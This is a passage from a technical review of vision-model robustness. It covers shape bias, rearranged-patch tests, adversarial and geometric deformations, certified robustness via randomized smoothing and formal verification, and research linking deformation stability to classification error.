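A shape bias learned in training may not transfer to new tasks either. Bowers et al. describe an experiment in which people and networks learned new categories that they could identify either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People mostly relied on shape, while networks relied on the other feature. Even a ResNet-50 that had already learned a shape bias relied on the other feature, although 49 of its 50 layers were frozen during the new training.

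Across the 86 networks, shape bias and the configural shape score had a correlation of 0.64. The configural score correlated more strongly than shape bias did with robustness to noise (0.81 against 0.62) and with reliance on the object instead of its background (0.76 against 0.32). These correlations don't establish that using arrangement makes a network robust. Many networks belong to families with similar designs and training data, and a better training method could improve all these scores at once.

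Cue-conflict pictures test shape mainly through the outer contour, but shading and internal edges also convey shape. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues rendered 120,000 pictures of 3D models with substituted textures, from many viewpoints, with and without shading. People classified the objects much better than the networks did.

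### Recent tests of global shape

More recent transformers do well on some other tests of shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines how 25 of them separate an object from its background. For each model, the researchers used photographs to fit a linear probe. The probe is a weighted sum of activations that labels each patch as object or background. They then replaced the textures in the photographs at random. For several models, the probe remained just as accurate, so the distinction could not have depended on familiar textures. Most models trained to recognise objects lost more accuracy.

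The study also used artificial pictures that isolate single cues. Most probes favoured surrounded or convex regions, as people tend to, but did not clearly favour symmetrical ones. Probes fitted directly to the symmetry pictures did much better, so the models contain information about symmetry that the original probes did not use to pick out the object.

Models trained on several views of the same scene also do well. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* tested them on sets of pictures in which one 3D object differs from the rest. Without any training on this task, the models matched the accuracy of 350 people, and their outputs predicted people's errors and reaction times.

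Vision-language models did badly on a test of topology, the properties of a pattern that survive stretching and bending, such as whether it is connected and how many holes it has. In *TopoPerception*, Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) showed seven models maze-like patterns of three topological kinds and asked the same multiple-choice question each time. Two of the five options were never correct, so guessing would give 20% among all five and 33.3% among the other three. On the easiest level, with 300 pictures, the models scored between 12% and 33.3%.

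Zhou and colleagues describe these results as consistent with random guessing, but 12% is too low for that and suggests that the models systematically chose wrong options. Among each company's models, the stronger reasoning models scored lower. The seven models tested, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have since been replaced by newer ones, so the results do not show how current models would perform.

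By contrast, Wang and Varma, in *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, reach a favourable conclusion about vision models that do not have to answer in words. The two findings are compatible because a vision-language model has to extract the pattern, understand the question and choose a letter, and its visual part may preserve information that the language part does not use.

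The tasks also require different abilities. A model can locate an object without being able to name it, or spot the odd one out among several 3D objects without being able to identify any of them. It can also name an animal from its face without representing the rest of its body. Differences in training matter too. People correctly name dotted drawings and shapes made of textured regions over 90% of the time, but the 15 networks in the *MindSet* study did far worse. Biscione and colleagues cite later work in which multimodal models, including GPT-4o, did much better on such pictures but still did worse than people on many simpler visual tasks.

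Even for a single network, conclusions can depend on how the tester analyses its activations. Suppose a layer has 100 activations, each either 1 or −1, and only one of them encodes whether the stroke in the line figure is above or below the bar. Moving the stroke below the bar flips that activation and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The cosine similarity between the layer's activations for the two pictures is then 0.98, which would suggest that the network barely represents the relation. A linear probe could decode the relation perfectly from the one activation. Neither method would show whether the network uses the relation to classify objects, which is why the anagram test is based on the labels the network assigns.

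### Rearrangement and deformation

Rearranging patches changes an image in discrete steps. The 16 pieces of an anagram have about 21 trillion possible orders, but no shape parameter varies continuously between them. A high configural shape score therefore does not show how a network responds to gradual changes in an object's proportions.

Anagrams expose a weakness that continuous deformation can miss. A smooth warp without folds keeps neighbouring parts next to each other, so a classifier that recognised the parts but ignored their arrangement might pass the test as long as the parts remained recognisable. The same applies to the optimised silhouettes, where local details of the outline could produce the label. In an anagram, the parts stay the same and the correct answer changes only because they are rearranged, so a classifier that ignored arrangement would score zero.

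The line figure could combine the two approaches. Let θ be the height of the stroke's midpoint above the bar. It is 4.5 pixels in the original figure and −4.5 after the relational change, and a tester can draw the figure at any height in between. Moving the stroke by one pixel alters about the same number of pixels each time, but the description changes only around θ = 0, where the stroke crosses the bar. If a network encodes the relation, its activations should change more there than at either end of the range. People could judge the same figures for comparison.

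## Training and certifying classifiers against deformation

Training on pixel attacks barely improved networks' use of the arrangement of parts, and it made ResNet-50 easier to fool with images that Dunn and colleagues made by editing the early layers of an image generator. It might still protect a classifier against simpler geometric changes if features that withstand one kind of interference tend to withstand others. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with rotations and shifts.

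### From pixel attacks to rotations and shifts

They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on pixel attacks in the maximum norm:

| Accuracy (%) | Unaltered | One random setting | Worst point on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 98.7 | 88.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 |

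Pixel training left the CIFAR-10 network almost as fragile as before and made the MNIST network much more fragile. The harm on MNIST came from shifts. Worst-case accuracy fell from 89.8% to 34.1% under shifts alone but stayed at about 71% under rotations alone. "Largely independent" therefore fairly describes the CIFAR-10 result but understates the harm on MNIST. The comparison does not include a pixel-trained network for ImageNet.

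They also combined the two attacks by adding pixel changes to a rotated and shifted picture, and the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses. If pixel changes alone lowered accuracy by 20 points and rotating and shifting alone lowered it by 30, the combination would lower it by about 50. A tester who tries only one kind of attack will underestimate an adversary who can use both.

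Gradient search easily gets stuck on rotations and shifts, so it can make a fragile network look robust. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 62.7% accuracy against 200 gradient steps, slightly more than against a single random rotation and shift. The worst of ten random choices reduced its accuracy to 20.1%. On ImageNet, accuracy was 63.1% under gradient search and 47.8% under the worst of ten.

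Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in one simple task, robustness to small pixel changes conflicts with robustness to small shifts. Each "image" is a grid of numbers. Suppose one number, x₀, is close to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while every other number averages only +0.01 or −0.01, depending on the class, and varies a lot. A pixel attack that changes each number by 0.02 reverses the weak evidence in the other numbers but hardly affects x₀, so a network that withstands it must rely on x₀. A shift of up to three pixels each way can move x₀ to any of 49 positions and hide it among the other numbers. A network that withstands the shift must ignore those positions and rely on the weak evidence elsewhere, which the pixel attack reverses.

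The proof works because a single informative pixel gets lost when it moves. An object in a photograph covers thousands of pixels that move together, so the conflict may be much milder there.

### Warps are a partial exception

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes warps in one of its comparisons. StAdv searches for a smooth displacement field that changes the classifier's label, Elastic distorts the image as if it were rubber, and Glitch imitates digital image faults.

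| Accuracy (%) of networks trained on | Unaltered | Maximum-norm pixel attack | StAdv | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks, Euclidean norm | 90.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 62.9 |
| Pixel attacks, maximum norm | 84.5 | 58.4 | 43.5 | 63.9 |
| Elastic | 89.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 78.6 |
| Glitch | 88.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |

Pixel training may have added only three or four points of accuracy on Elastic, since the pixel-trained networks reach 63% to 64% and the network trained on Glitch reaches 60%. On StAdv the transfer is large, at least from pixel attacks bounded in the maximum norm. A network trained on those attacks kept 43.5% accuracy, whereas one trained on Elastic, which is also a warp, kept 0.8%. A likely reason is that StAdv, like ADef, moves points a short distance wherever that does the most damage, so the result resembles pixel noise along the edges.

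*Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) sets an explicit limit on how far the points may move, small enough that people should not notice the warp. It argues that the StAdv method encourages smoothness without directly limiting the deformation, which makes the strength of an attack hard to state.

None of this shows how pixel training affects robustness to changes in object shape, because rotations and shifts change only pose and a warp bends the whole picture. A network could lose accuracy under both kinds of change and still recognise a chair with unusually long legs, or it could stay accurate under both and fail to recognise the chair.

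### Random augmentation and worst-of-ten training

The simplest remedy is to rotate and shift each training picture at random, so that the network learns to give all the versions the same label. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with a harsher method, which applies ten random combinations of rotation and shift to each picture, runs the network on all ten versions, and trains only on the one with the highest loss. This method takes about six times as long as ordinary training. They also tried voting, in which the trained network classifies several slightly rotated and shifted copies of a test picture and outputs the most common label.

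Random augmentation alone raised worst-case accuracy to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, where worst-of-ten training with the same range reached 69.2%. ImageNet was harder:

| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Unaltered | Worst on grid | Worst on grid, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.96 | 31.42 | 40.21 |
| Random augmentation, up to 40° | 66.19 | 33.86 | 46.98 |
| Worst of ten, up to 30° | 76.14 | 52.76 | 56.45 |

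The paper's headline comparison is 56% for its best model against 34% for a standard network with extra augmentation. The best model uses both worst-of-ten training and voting, while the standard network uses neither. The gap is about nine points when both networks use voting and about 19 when neither does.

The augmented network may also be a weak baseline. Its worst-case accuracy under shifts alone was 44.6%, far below the ordinary network's 60.4% and close to the 45.2% of a network trained without the usual random cropping. Training on shifted images should not reduce accuracy under shifts, so something else about its training probably did.

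Training on rotated images can also teach a network about the image border instead of the object. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated images with black corners had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% on test images with black corners, but 40.6% when mirrored content filled the corners. Alternating between the two fillings during training changed these accuracies to 57.0% and 52.6%, respectively.

In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang are more optimistic about random augmentation. They tested 24 changes, eight of them geometric, including elastic distortion and a piecewise warp. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on one random version of each picture worked about as well as training on the worst of ten. Random augmentation raised one network's accuracy against rotation from 50% to 82.7%. On the full ImageNet, training on a single geometric change raised accuracy against that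 change by 27.8 points on average, whereas Engstrom and colleagues gained less than three. The baselines differ, since Sehwag's networks started with no augmentation, and the full ImageNet results don't include a worst-of-ten network.

Robustness to one geometric change partly carried over to the others, by an average of 21 points on the subset and 10 on the full ImageNet. This is encouraging when not every deformation can be listed in advance. Elastic distortion remained among the hardest changes even after training, and the search for it was weak. Sehwag and colleagues kept the worst of 50 random draws, which is enough for a single angle but covers almost none of the possible elastic fields. A search like ADef's would probably find many more errors.

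They also found little conflict between geometric and pixel training. Adding pixel attacks with a bound of 2/255 to the mixture raised accuracy under such attacks from 0% to 64% on the ten-class subset, and lowered accuracy under the other changes by between 1% and 5%. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reported a less favourable result. Alternating between attacks gave the best balance, but in most settings the best jointly trained network still did worse than networks trained for one kind of attack.

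### Networks with a deformation component

Another approach builds some tolerance into the network's design instead of relying on augmented examples. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) averages each feature over the whole image, so that its position matters less. This made networks much more robust to shifts but gave no significant improvement under rotation or scaling. An average over positions stays the same when a feature moves, but not when it rotates or changes size.

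A spatial transformer handles more kinds of change. One part of the network estimates how the image has been transformed, undoes that transformation, and passes the result to the classifier. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) compares several versions under random shearing, scaling and rotation, and describes plain augmentation as hard to beat. The original datasets contain too little variation in angle and size, so all of the networks were trained on augmented images. The paper's own version did better than most rivals, but as a supplement to augmentation rather than a replacement for it.

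*Geo-SIC* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) uses deformation as evidence about the label instead of undoing it. The network learns a template picture for each class, such as a typical triangle. For each image, it estimates the diffeomorphism that turns the template into that image and stores it as a few low-frequency coefficients. The classifier then combines features of this deformation with ordinary image features. Training jointly penalises a poor match between the deformed template and the image, a rough deformation, and a wrong label. A diffeomorphism cannot tear or glue, so it can make a mug wider but cannot remove its handle.

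The experiments used 50,000 simple drawings in five classes (circles, clouds, envelopes, squares and triangles) and 373 brain scans from 150 older people, about half of whom had dementia. With ResNet-18 as the base, the method raised accuracy from 87.5% to 93.5% on the drawings and from 80.5% to 87.3% on the scans. The gain on the scans is less certain because a test set of 15% contains only about 56 scans, so the difference amounts to about four of them. The paper also describes dividing the data by image. If scans of the same person were in both the training and test sets, the network could partly recognise the person instead of the disease.

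Geo-SIC is designed around deformation, but its robustness test changed only pixel brightness. The test added a noise pattern at three strengths, and Geo-SIC scored about ten points higher than an ordinary network. This suggests that shape features help when brightness becomes unreliable, but the test did not measure robustness to worst-case deformation.

The 2024 successor addresses a different weakness. Hossain, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Shape Representation Learning For Image Classification*, point out that shape features can mislead too. Brains shrink with age as well as with Alzheimer's disease, so a network may learn to detect age. Their method divides the training data into groups, such as age groups, and minimises

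Σ [R_e + λ · (slope of R_e)²],

where R_e is the average loss in group e and λ is the weight of the penalty. The slope measures how R_e would change if the classifier made all its scores slightly stronger or weaker. If the slope is zero in every group, no group would gain from such an adjustment, which suggests that the features have the same relation to the label in all of them.

They tested it on 3,000 coloured drawings, 690 brain scans grouped by age, and 510 videos of beating hearts grouped by whether the patient had heart failure. In the drawings, colour predicted the label in training but was misleading in the test.

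| Accuracy (%) | Image features only | With shape features | With the group penalty | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured drawings | 48.7 | 52.2 | 71.1 | 87.6 |
| Brain scans | 70.7 | 74.0 | 72.7 | 84.4 |
| Heart videos | 79.7 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 88.8 |

On the drawings, shape features alone added less than four points. A network can have an explicit description of shape and still rely on colour if colour is the easier cue during training. (The top score on the drawings is surprisingly high. The researchers changed 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that used only shape should score about 75%, unless the test used the original labels.)

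Hossain and colleagues did not search for harmful deformations either. Both methods provide evidence that shape features can improve accuracy and make it more stable when colour, noise or age changes, but neither has been tested against the kind of search that worst-of-ten training was designed to withstand.

### Certifying by smoothing over shape parameters

A search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that the classifier's prediction stays the same for every deformation setting within a stated range. In *DeformRS*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021) obtain such a certificate by randomised smoothing, which other researchers had developed for pixel noise.

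Start with any classifier K and a parametrised transformation T. Instead of classifying the picture once, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the shape parameters θ, draws the picture for each noisy setting, and collects the answers of K as votes. Let p_A be the share of votes for the leading label and p_B the share for the runner-up. The leading label then stays in the lead for every change ξ to the parameters with

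‖ξ‖₂ ≤ σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.05 × 2.56 ≈ 0.128. DeformRS measures positions on a scale from −1 to 1 across the image, so if the parameters are a horizontal and a vertical shift, a radius of 0.128 is about two pixels on a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image.

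This is because a small change in θ only shifts the cloud of noisy settings, so the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, all the votes for the leading label come from the side the cloud is moving away from, and all the votes for the runner-up come from the side it is moving towards. Even then, the leading label's share falls only to Φ(1.28 − ‖ξ‖/σ), and the runner-up's rises only to Φ(−1.28 + ‖ξ‖/σ). Both shares equal 50% at ‖ξ‖ = 0.128, and the leading label stays ahead for any smaller ‖ξ‖.

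A program estimates the shares by sampling because it can't compute them exactly. The calculation has to use a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B, as *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) explains. DeformRS uses 100 samples to choose the label and 100,000 to bound its share, and allows a 0.1% chance that a bound is wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 samples get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

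The main drawback of randomized smoothing is the amount of sampling it needs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says that it usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per input, but that it can handle networks too large for other kinds of proof. The paper also says that smoothing was designed for classification. A vision-language model that answers in free text has no fixed list of labels to vote on.

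For rotation, Alfarra and colleagues draw the angle uniformly between −λ and λ instead, and the radius becomes λ(p_A − p_B). With λ = 18° and the same vote shares, it is 14.4°. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least the stated radius:

| Certified accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 30° on MNIST and 10° elsewhere | 96.9 | 91.8 | 39.0 |
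| Scaling, up to 20% (15% on ImageNet) | 98.7 | 90.3 | 42.8 |
| Shift, up to 5 pixels | 99.2 | 88.8 | 48.2 |

On ImageNet, an earlier smoothing method achieved certified accuracies of 33.0% for rotation, 31.0% for scaling and 63.3% for shifts, so DeformRS was better on the first two and clearly worse on the third. The DeformRS network for shifts classified only about 52% of unshifted images correctly, which suggests poor training rather than a weak certificate. Each figure in the table comes from a network trained on that deformation, at the noise level that gave the best result. When rotation by 10 degrees, scaling by 20% and a shift of five pixels were combined, one CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 50.4%.

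### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to K, and only to changes in the parameters that received noise. If the only such parameter is a rotation angle, the program has sampled only rotated versions of the picture. A bent picture is not a rotation of the original, so the votes on it could favour any class, and sampling more angles would not extend the certificate to it. Adding noise to shift and scale as well would still not cover a chair with longer legs, because no rotation, shift or scaling of the flat picture lengthens the legs without changing the seat.

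A less obvious limit is that the proof assumes an adversary adds ξ to the parameters before the program draws the image. In practice, a classifier usually receives an image that is already rotated or enlarged, and the smoothing then transforms it a second time. Two scalings multiply, so 1.2 followed by 1.1 gives 1.32, whereas adding the parameters gives 1.3. Two rotations add, but the image is interpolated twice and may lose its corners. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that most of the earlier methods they list face a different kind of adversary and are not directly comparable, so part of their advantage over those methods may come from solving an easier problem.

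Using more parameters extends the guarantee to more kinds of deformation but weakens it. DeformRS can add noise to the whole displacement field, which covers every possible warp. It certified 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of two pixels, but that radius limits the Euclidean norm of all 1,024 displacement vectors together. If every point moves equally, each can move by at most 2/32, or about 0.06 pixels. Shifting the whole picture by two pixels gives a norm of 64, which is 32 times the certified radius.

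An intermediate option uses eight low-frequency cosine coefficients, which bend the image smoothly. At a radius of 0.2, certified accuracy was about 90% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. This is the closest DeformRS comes to certifying a change of outline. However, the researchers admit that the set of certified warps is hard to interpret, and they show samples from it instead of describing it.

A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same under deformation. If the deformation changes the label people would give the image, keeping the same answer is an error. The guarantee for the digit network that Tramèr and colleagues tested has the same limitation.

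### Certificates without sampling

Aviation and other regulated industries may want a guarantee with no chance of sampling error. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes Super-DeepG, a program that provides such a guarantee for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. As a picture rotates, the brightness of each pixel traces a curve. Super-DeepG samples a few angles and draws one straight line below the curve and one above it.

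These lines might cross the curve between the samples, so the program corrects them using a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. Suppose the curve lies 0.02 above the lower line in the middle of an interval 0.1 degrees wide, and the gap changes by at most 0.3 per degree. The gap is then at least 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.005 throughout the interval, so the line stays below the curve. If the result were negative, the program would lower the line by that amount. A verifier then computes which scores the network could give to any picture between the two sets of lines.

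An older program, DeepG, used the same idea but ran step by step. Super-DeepG handles all pixels and intervals at once on a graphics processor. Both certified 98% of 100 MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, but Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds per digit, compared with 211 for DeepG. On CIFAR-10, both certified 65% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, while the network labelled 74% correctly without rotation. The 65% is lower than the 91.8% for DeformRS, but the network is different and the guarantee is stronger. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to five degrees.

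Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend this approach to perspective. When a camera moves, its view of a flat object such as a traffic sign changes by a homography, a transformation that can make parallel edges converge. They tried to certify standard test networks, some of them trained on pixel attacks, for camera turns of up to five degrees. They could certify 61% of MNIST digits and 69% of CIFAR-10 pictures when the camera rolled, which only rotates the picture, but 25% and 7% when it turned sideways. They could not certify any traffic sign pictures for any movement. For a network that detects whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of one degree.

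A missing certificate cannot establish that a network is weak, though they interpret these results that way. The space between the lines also contains images that no camera position produces, and the verifier may have failed on one of those. On traffic signs, 178 of the runs timed out. Narrower intervals might also help. With Super-DeepG, cutting the intervals from six degrees to one raised the certified share of MNIST digits from 86% to 98% for the same network. An attack on the uncertified signs would show how many of them the network misclassifies.

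All of these certificates concern the position of the camera or the bending of a flat picture, but the smoothing argument would also work for an object's own proportions, because it needs only a list of numbers and a program that renders an image from them. A tester with a 3D model of a chair could add noise to θ, the fraction by which the legs are lengthened, render the chair 100,000 times and count the classifier's votes. With σ = 0.1 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the label would provably stay the same for legs up to 12.8% longer or shorter. The guarantee would hold only for that model under the camera and lighting used for the renderings, not for a photograph of a similar chair.

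## Tolerance of small deformations and ordinary test error

Augmentation and smoothing deliberately make a classifier more tolerant of deformation. A network may also acquire some tolerance from ordinary training, because the photographs in each class already show many slightly different shapes. One theory is that this tolerance is a large part of why networks can learn to classify images at all. If so, more tolerant networks should also make fewer errors on undistorted test images.

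### Why deformations might make images learnable

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁹²⁵ possible pictures, and the training set has 50,000. In *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, Mallat (2016) explains that the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so learning from few examples is possible only if the correct labels follow some strong regularity. Knowing that small shifts leave a label unchanged helps little, because a shift has only two parameters. Small smooth deformations have many more, so if they also leave labels unchanged, one labelled picture determines the label of a huge family of others.

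Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, turned this idea into a condition on a classifier. They did not ask for complete invariance, because a handwritten 1 can bend gradually into a 7. Instead, a small deformation τ should cause only a small change in the internal description Φ(x) that the classifier works from:

‖Φ(warped x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · ‖x‖ · (steepest slope of τ),

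where C is a constant. A plain shift has a slope of zero, so it must leave Φ unchanged. A warp whose slope never exceeds 0.063 may change Φ by at most 0.063 · C · ‖x‖.

Some descriptions of a picture stay the same when it shifts but change greatly when it is slightly deformed. The strengths of its Fourier frequencies are one example. If fine stripes repeat 100 times across a picture and a 2% stretch reduces that to 98, the peak moves to a different frequency, and the two descriptions barely overlap. Bruna and Mallat therefore built a network from wavelets, which are short ripples of several sizes and orientations. The network filters the picture with them, takes absolute values, averages over a neighbourhood, and repeats. Its filters are fixed in advance, yet it matched the best results of its time on handwritten digits and textures.

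That success shows that a classifier designed to be stable can work well on simple images. It does not show whether ordinary networks become stable through training, or whether the more stable ones make fewer errors. The theory also does not specify how far an image can be deformed before its label changes. Mallat notes that the same bend can preserve one digit but turn another into a different digit.

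### Sampling a typical deformation

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, set out to measure both. They needed typical deformations, not the harmful ones that a search like ADef finds, so they used the distribution with maximum entropy. This is the most random distribution possible once the average steepness of the displacement field is fixed. It gives the horizontal displacement

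τ_u = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

where i and j are positive whole numbers, and u and v run from 0 to 1 across the picture. Each C_ij is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²). The vertical displacement has the same form with separate draws. All the sines are zero at the border, so the frame of the picture stays in place.

The temperature T sets the strength of the deformation, and quadrupling it doubles every displacement. The cut-off c sets the finest ripple, because the sum includes only terms with i² + j² ≤ c². With c = 3, these are (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), so eight random numbers describe the deformation. At this cut-off, T ≈ 0.0019 gives a root-mean-square displacement of one pixel on a 32-pixel picture. The broadest bend, C₁₁, typically has an amplitude of one pixel and the finest, C₂₂, half a pixel. A higher cut-off adds finer ripples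 and requires a lower T to avoid folding.

### Deformation compared with noise

Let f(x) be the network's whole list of scores for picture x. Petrini and colleagues define

R_f = typical ‖f(warped x) − f(x)‖² ÷ typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

The noise η is a random change to all the pixel values, with the same Euclidean norm as the average change the warps cause. "Typical" means the median over test pictures and random draws. If warping changes the scores by a squared distance of 0.5 and noise changes them by 5, R_f is 0.1. A value of 1 means a smooth warp changes the scores as much as noise of the same size.

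The one-pixel edge shift worked out earlier for a CIFAR-10 picture has a Euclidean norm of about 9.8. Noise with the same norm, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, changes each value by about 0.18, or 45 of the 255 brightness steps, which anyone would see as heavy grain.

R_f measures how much the scores move, whether or not the label changes, but it does not measure the worst case. Petrini and colleagues found ResNet-101, among other networks, to be relatively stable under random one-pixel bends on ImageNet. Yet ADef made the same architecture misclassify nearly every photograph with even smaller displacements.

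### Results for 15 architectures

Before training, R_f was close to 1 for every architecture and data set. After training, it usually lay between 0.01 and 0.1 for two strong families, ResNet and EfficientNet, on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. R_f began to fall only once the training set reached about a thousand images, and it kept falling as the set grew. The drop was spread across the layers.

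Weaker designs did not show this pattern. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives input from the whole picture, R_f rose above 1 during training. LeNet, an early convolutional network, reached about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other data sets tested.

The researchers then trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10 and compared R_f with the test error ε, the share of ordinary test pictures that a network mislabels. The results fit

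ε ≈ 0.2 √R_f,

with a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithms of the two quantities. For R_f = 0.01, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, an error of 2%. For R_f = 0.04, it gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. Halving the error therefore goes with cutting R_f to a quarter. The best current CIFAR-10 model, with an error of 0.5%, would need an R_f of about 0.0006, well below the usual range in the 2021 measurements, so newer models could put the formula to a hard test.

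The 15 architectures range from small fully connected networks to EfficientNets pretrained on ImageNet. Old and new designs differ in many ways besides R_f, and these differences may explain some of the correlation.

### What the denominator contributes

The ratio R_f = D_f/G_f can fall because D_f, the sensitivity to deformation, shrinks or because G_f, the sensitivity to noise, grows. Petrini and colleagues measure the two separately, each normalised by the typical squared difference between the scores of two unrelated test pictures.

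Suppose two networks both have D_f = 0.02, but G_f is 0.2 for the first and 2 for the second. They tolerate deformation equally well, yet R_f is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, and the formula predicts errors of 6.3% and 2%. The correlations with test error show that this is more than a theoretical worry:

| Data set | D_f (deformation) | G_f (noise) | R_f (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
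| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| SVHN (photographed digits) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

On CIFAR-10, sensitivity to noise (G_f) tracks error more closely than sensitivity to deformation (D_f) does, and, unexpectedly, the better networks are more sensitive to noise. With more training data, G_f always rose, while D_f rose in some cases and fell in others. On SVHN, by contrast, D_f alone tracks error more closely than the ratio does. The figure of 0.97 is the highest of five, and on three of the data sets the ratio is little better than D_f alone, or worse.

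The simple hypothesis that good networks are those whose output barely changes under deformation gets only moderate support. Petrini and colleagues propose a relative version, in which a good network reacts strongly to most changes but much less to deformations. Their explanation uses a task where each example has two numbers, a and b, and only the sign of a determines the label. Suppose two training examples with different labels have a = 0.1 and a = −0.1, and their b values are 5 apart. A network that uses b can change its answer gradually over that distance, while a network that ignores b has to change its answer steeply, within 0.2, at every value of b. The network that ignores b will classify new examples better, but noise in a will disturb it more.

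This is a plausible reason for G_f to rise in good networks, but it does not make a high G_f useful in itself. Adding a component that responds strongly only to pixel noise would lower R_f without improving classification.

### How pooling changes both sensitivities

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, found a single mechanism that changes both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Networks gain tolerance partly by spatial pooling, which averages neighbouring activations, discarding the exact position of a feature. They also combine channels, the outputs of different filters. If one filter detects an edge and another detects the same edge slightly rotated, their sum responds to both.

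To separate the two kinds of pooling, the researchers randomly rewired the connections between channels in trained networks, leaving each filter intact. R_f still fell from layer to layer, but less than before the rewiring, so the networks must use both kinds. Many of the filters had also become smoother during training, as averaging requires.

In most of these networks, pooling does not fully cancel random noise, because each activation first passes through a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero. Noise of +1, −1, +1, −1 would average to zero, but the rectifier turns it into 1, 0, 1, 0, which averages 0.5. Further pooling cannot remove this average.

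According to calculations for a toy task, in which a network judges whether two bright pixels are closer together than a set distance, doubling the width of the region over which a layer pools cuts sensitivity to deformation to a quarter and doubles sensitivity to noise. The ratio of deformation sensitivity to noise sensitivity therefore falls to an eighth, with a factor of four from real tolerance of deformation and a factor of two from greater fragility to noise. These figures are for networks that pool at every position. If the networks skip positions, each factor is two. On CIFAR-10, the correlations with test error persisted when the training pictures contained some noise, so they are not just a side effect of training on clean pictures.

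### Parts and their synonyms

None of this explains why error should fall along with R_f. In his thesis, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning Invariant Representations*, Petrini (2023) acknowledges that there was no theory of the correlation. He proposes that networks learn to tolerate small movements together with what he calls synonyms, which are different versions of a part that mean the same thing, such as a dog's drooping and pricked ears.

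Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, tested this proposal on artificial data. Each class generates a few large features, and each feature generates smaller ones by any of m equivalent rules, through L levels. Blanks surround the informative features, and a feature can move within its own blanks without changing the label. For convolutional networks, the number of training examples needed was roughly proportional to

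(s₀ + 1)² · n · m^L,

where n is the number of classes and s₀ the number of blanks per feature. With ten classes, ten synonyms and two levels, the product is 1,000 without blanks and 9,000 with two blanks per feature.

Test error, sensitivity to movement and sensitivity to synonyms all dropped at about the same number of training examples. Tomasini and Wyart argue that every version of a feature, whether moved or replaced by a synonym, has the same statistical link to the label. Once there are enough examples to distinguish that link from chance, training groups all the versions at once. On this account, tolerance of deformation is largely a sign that a network has learned how objects are made of parts. Forcing a network to be tolerant might therefore not make it learn this structure.

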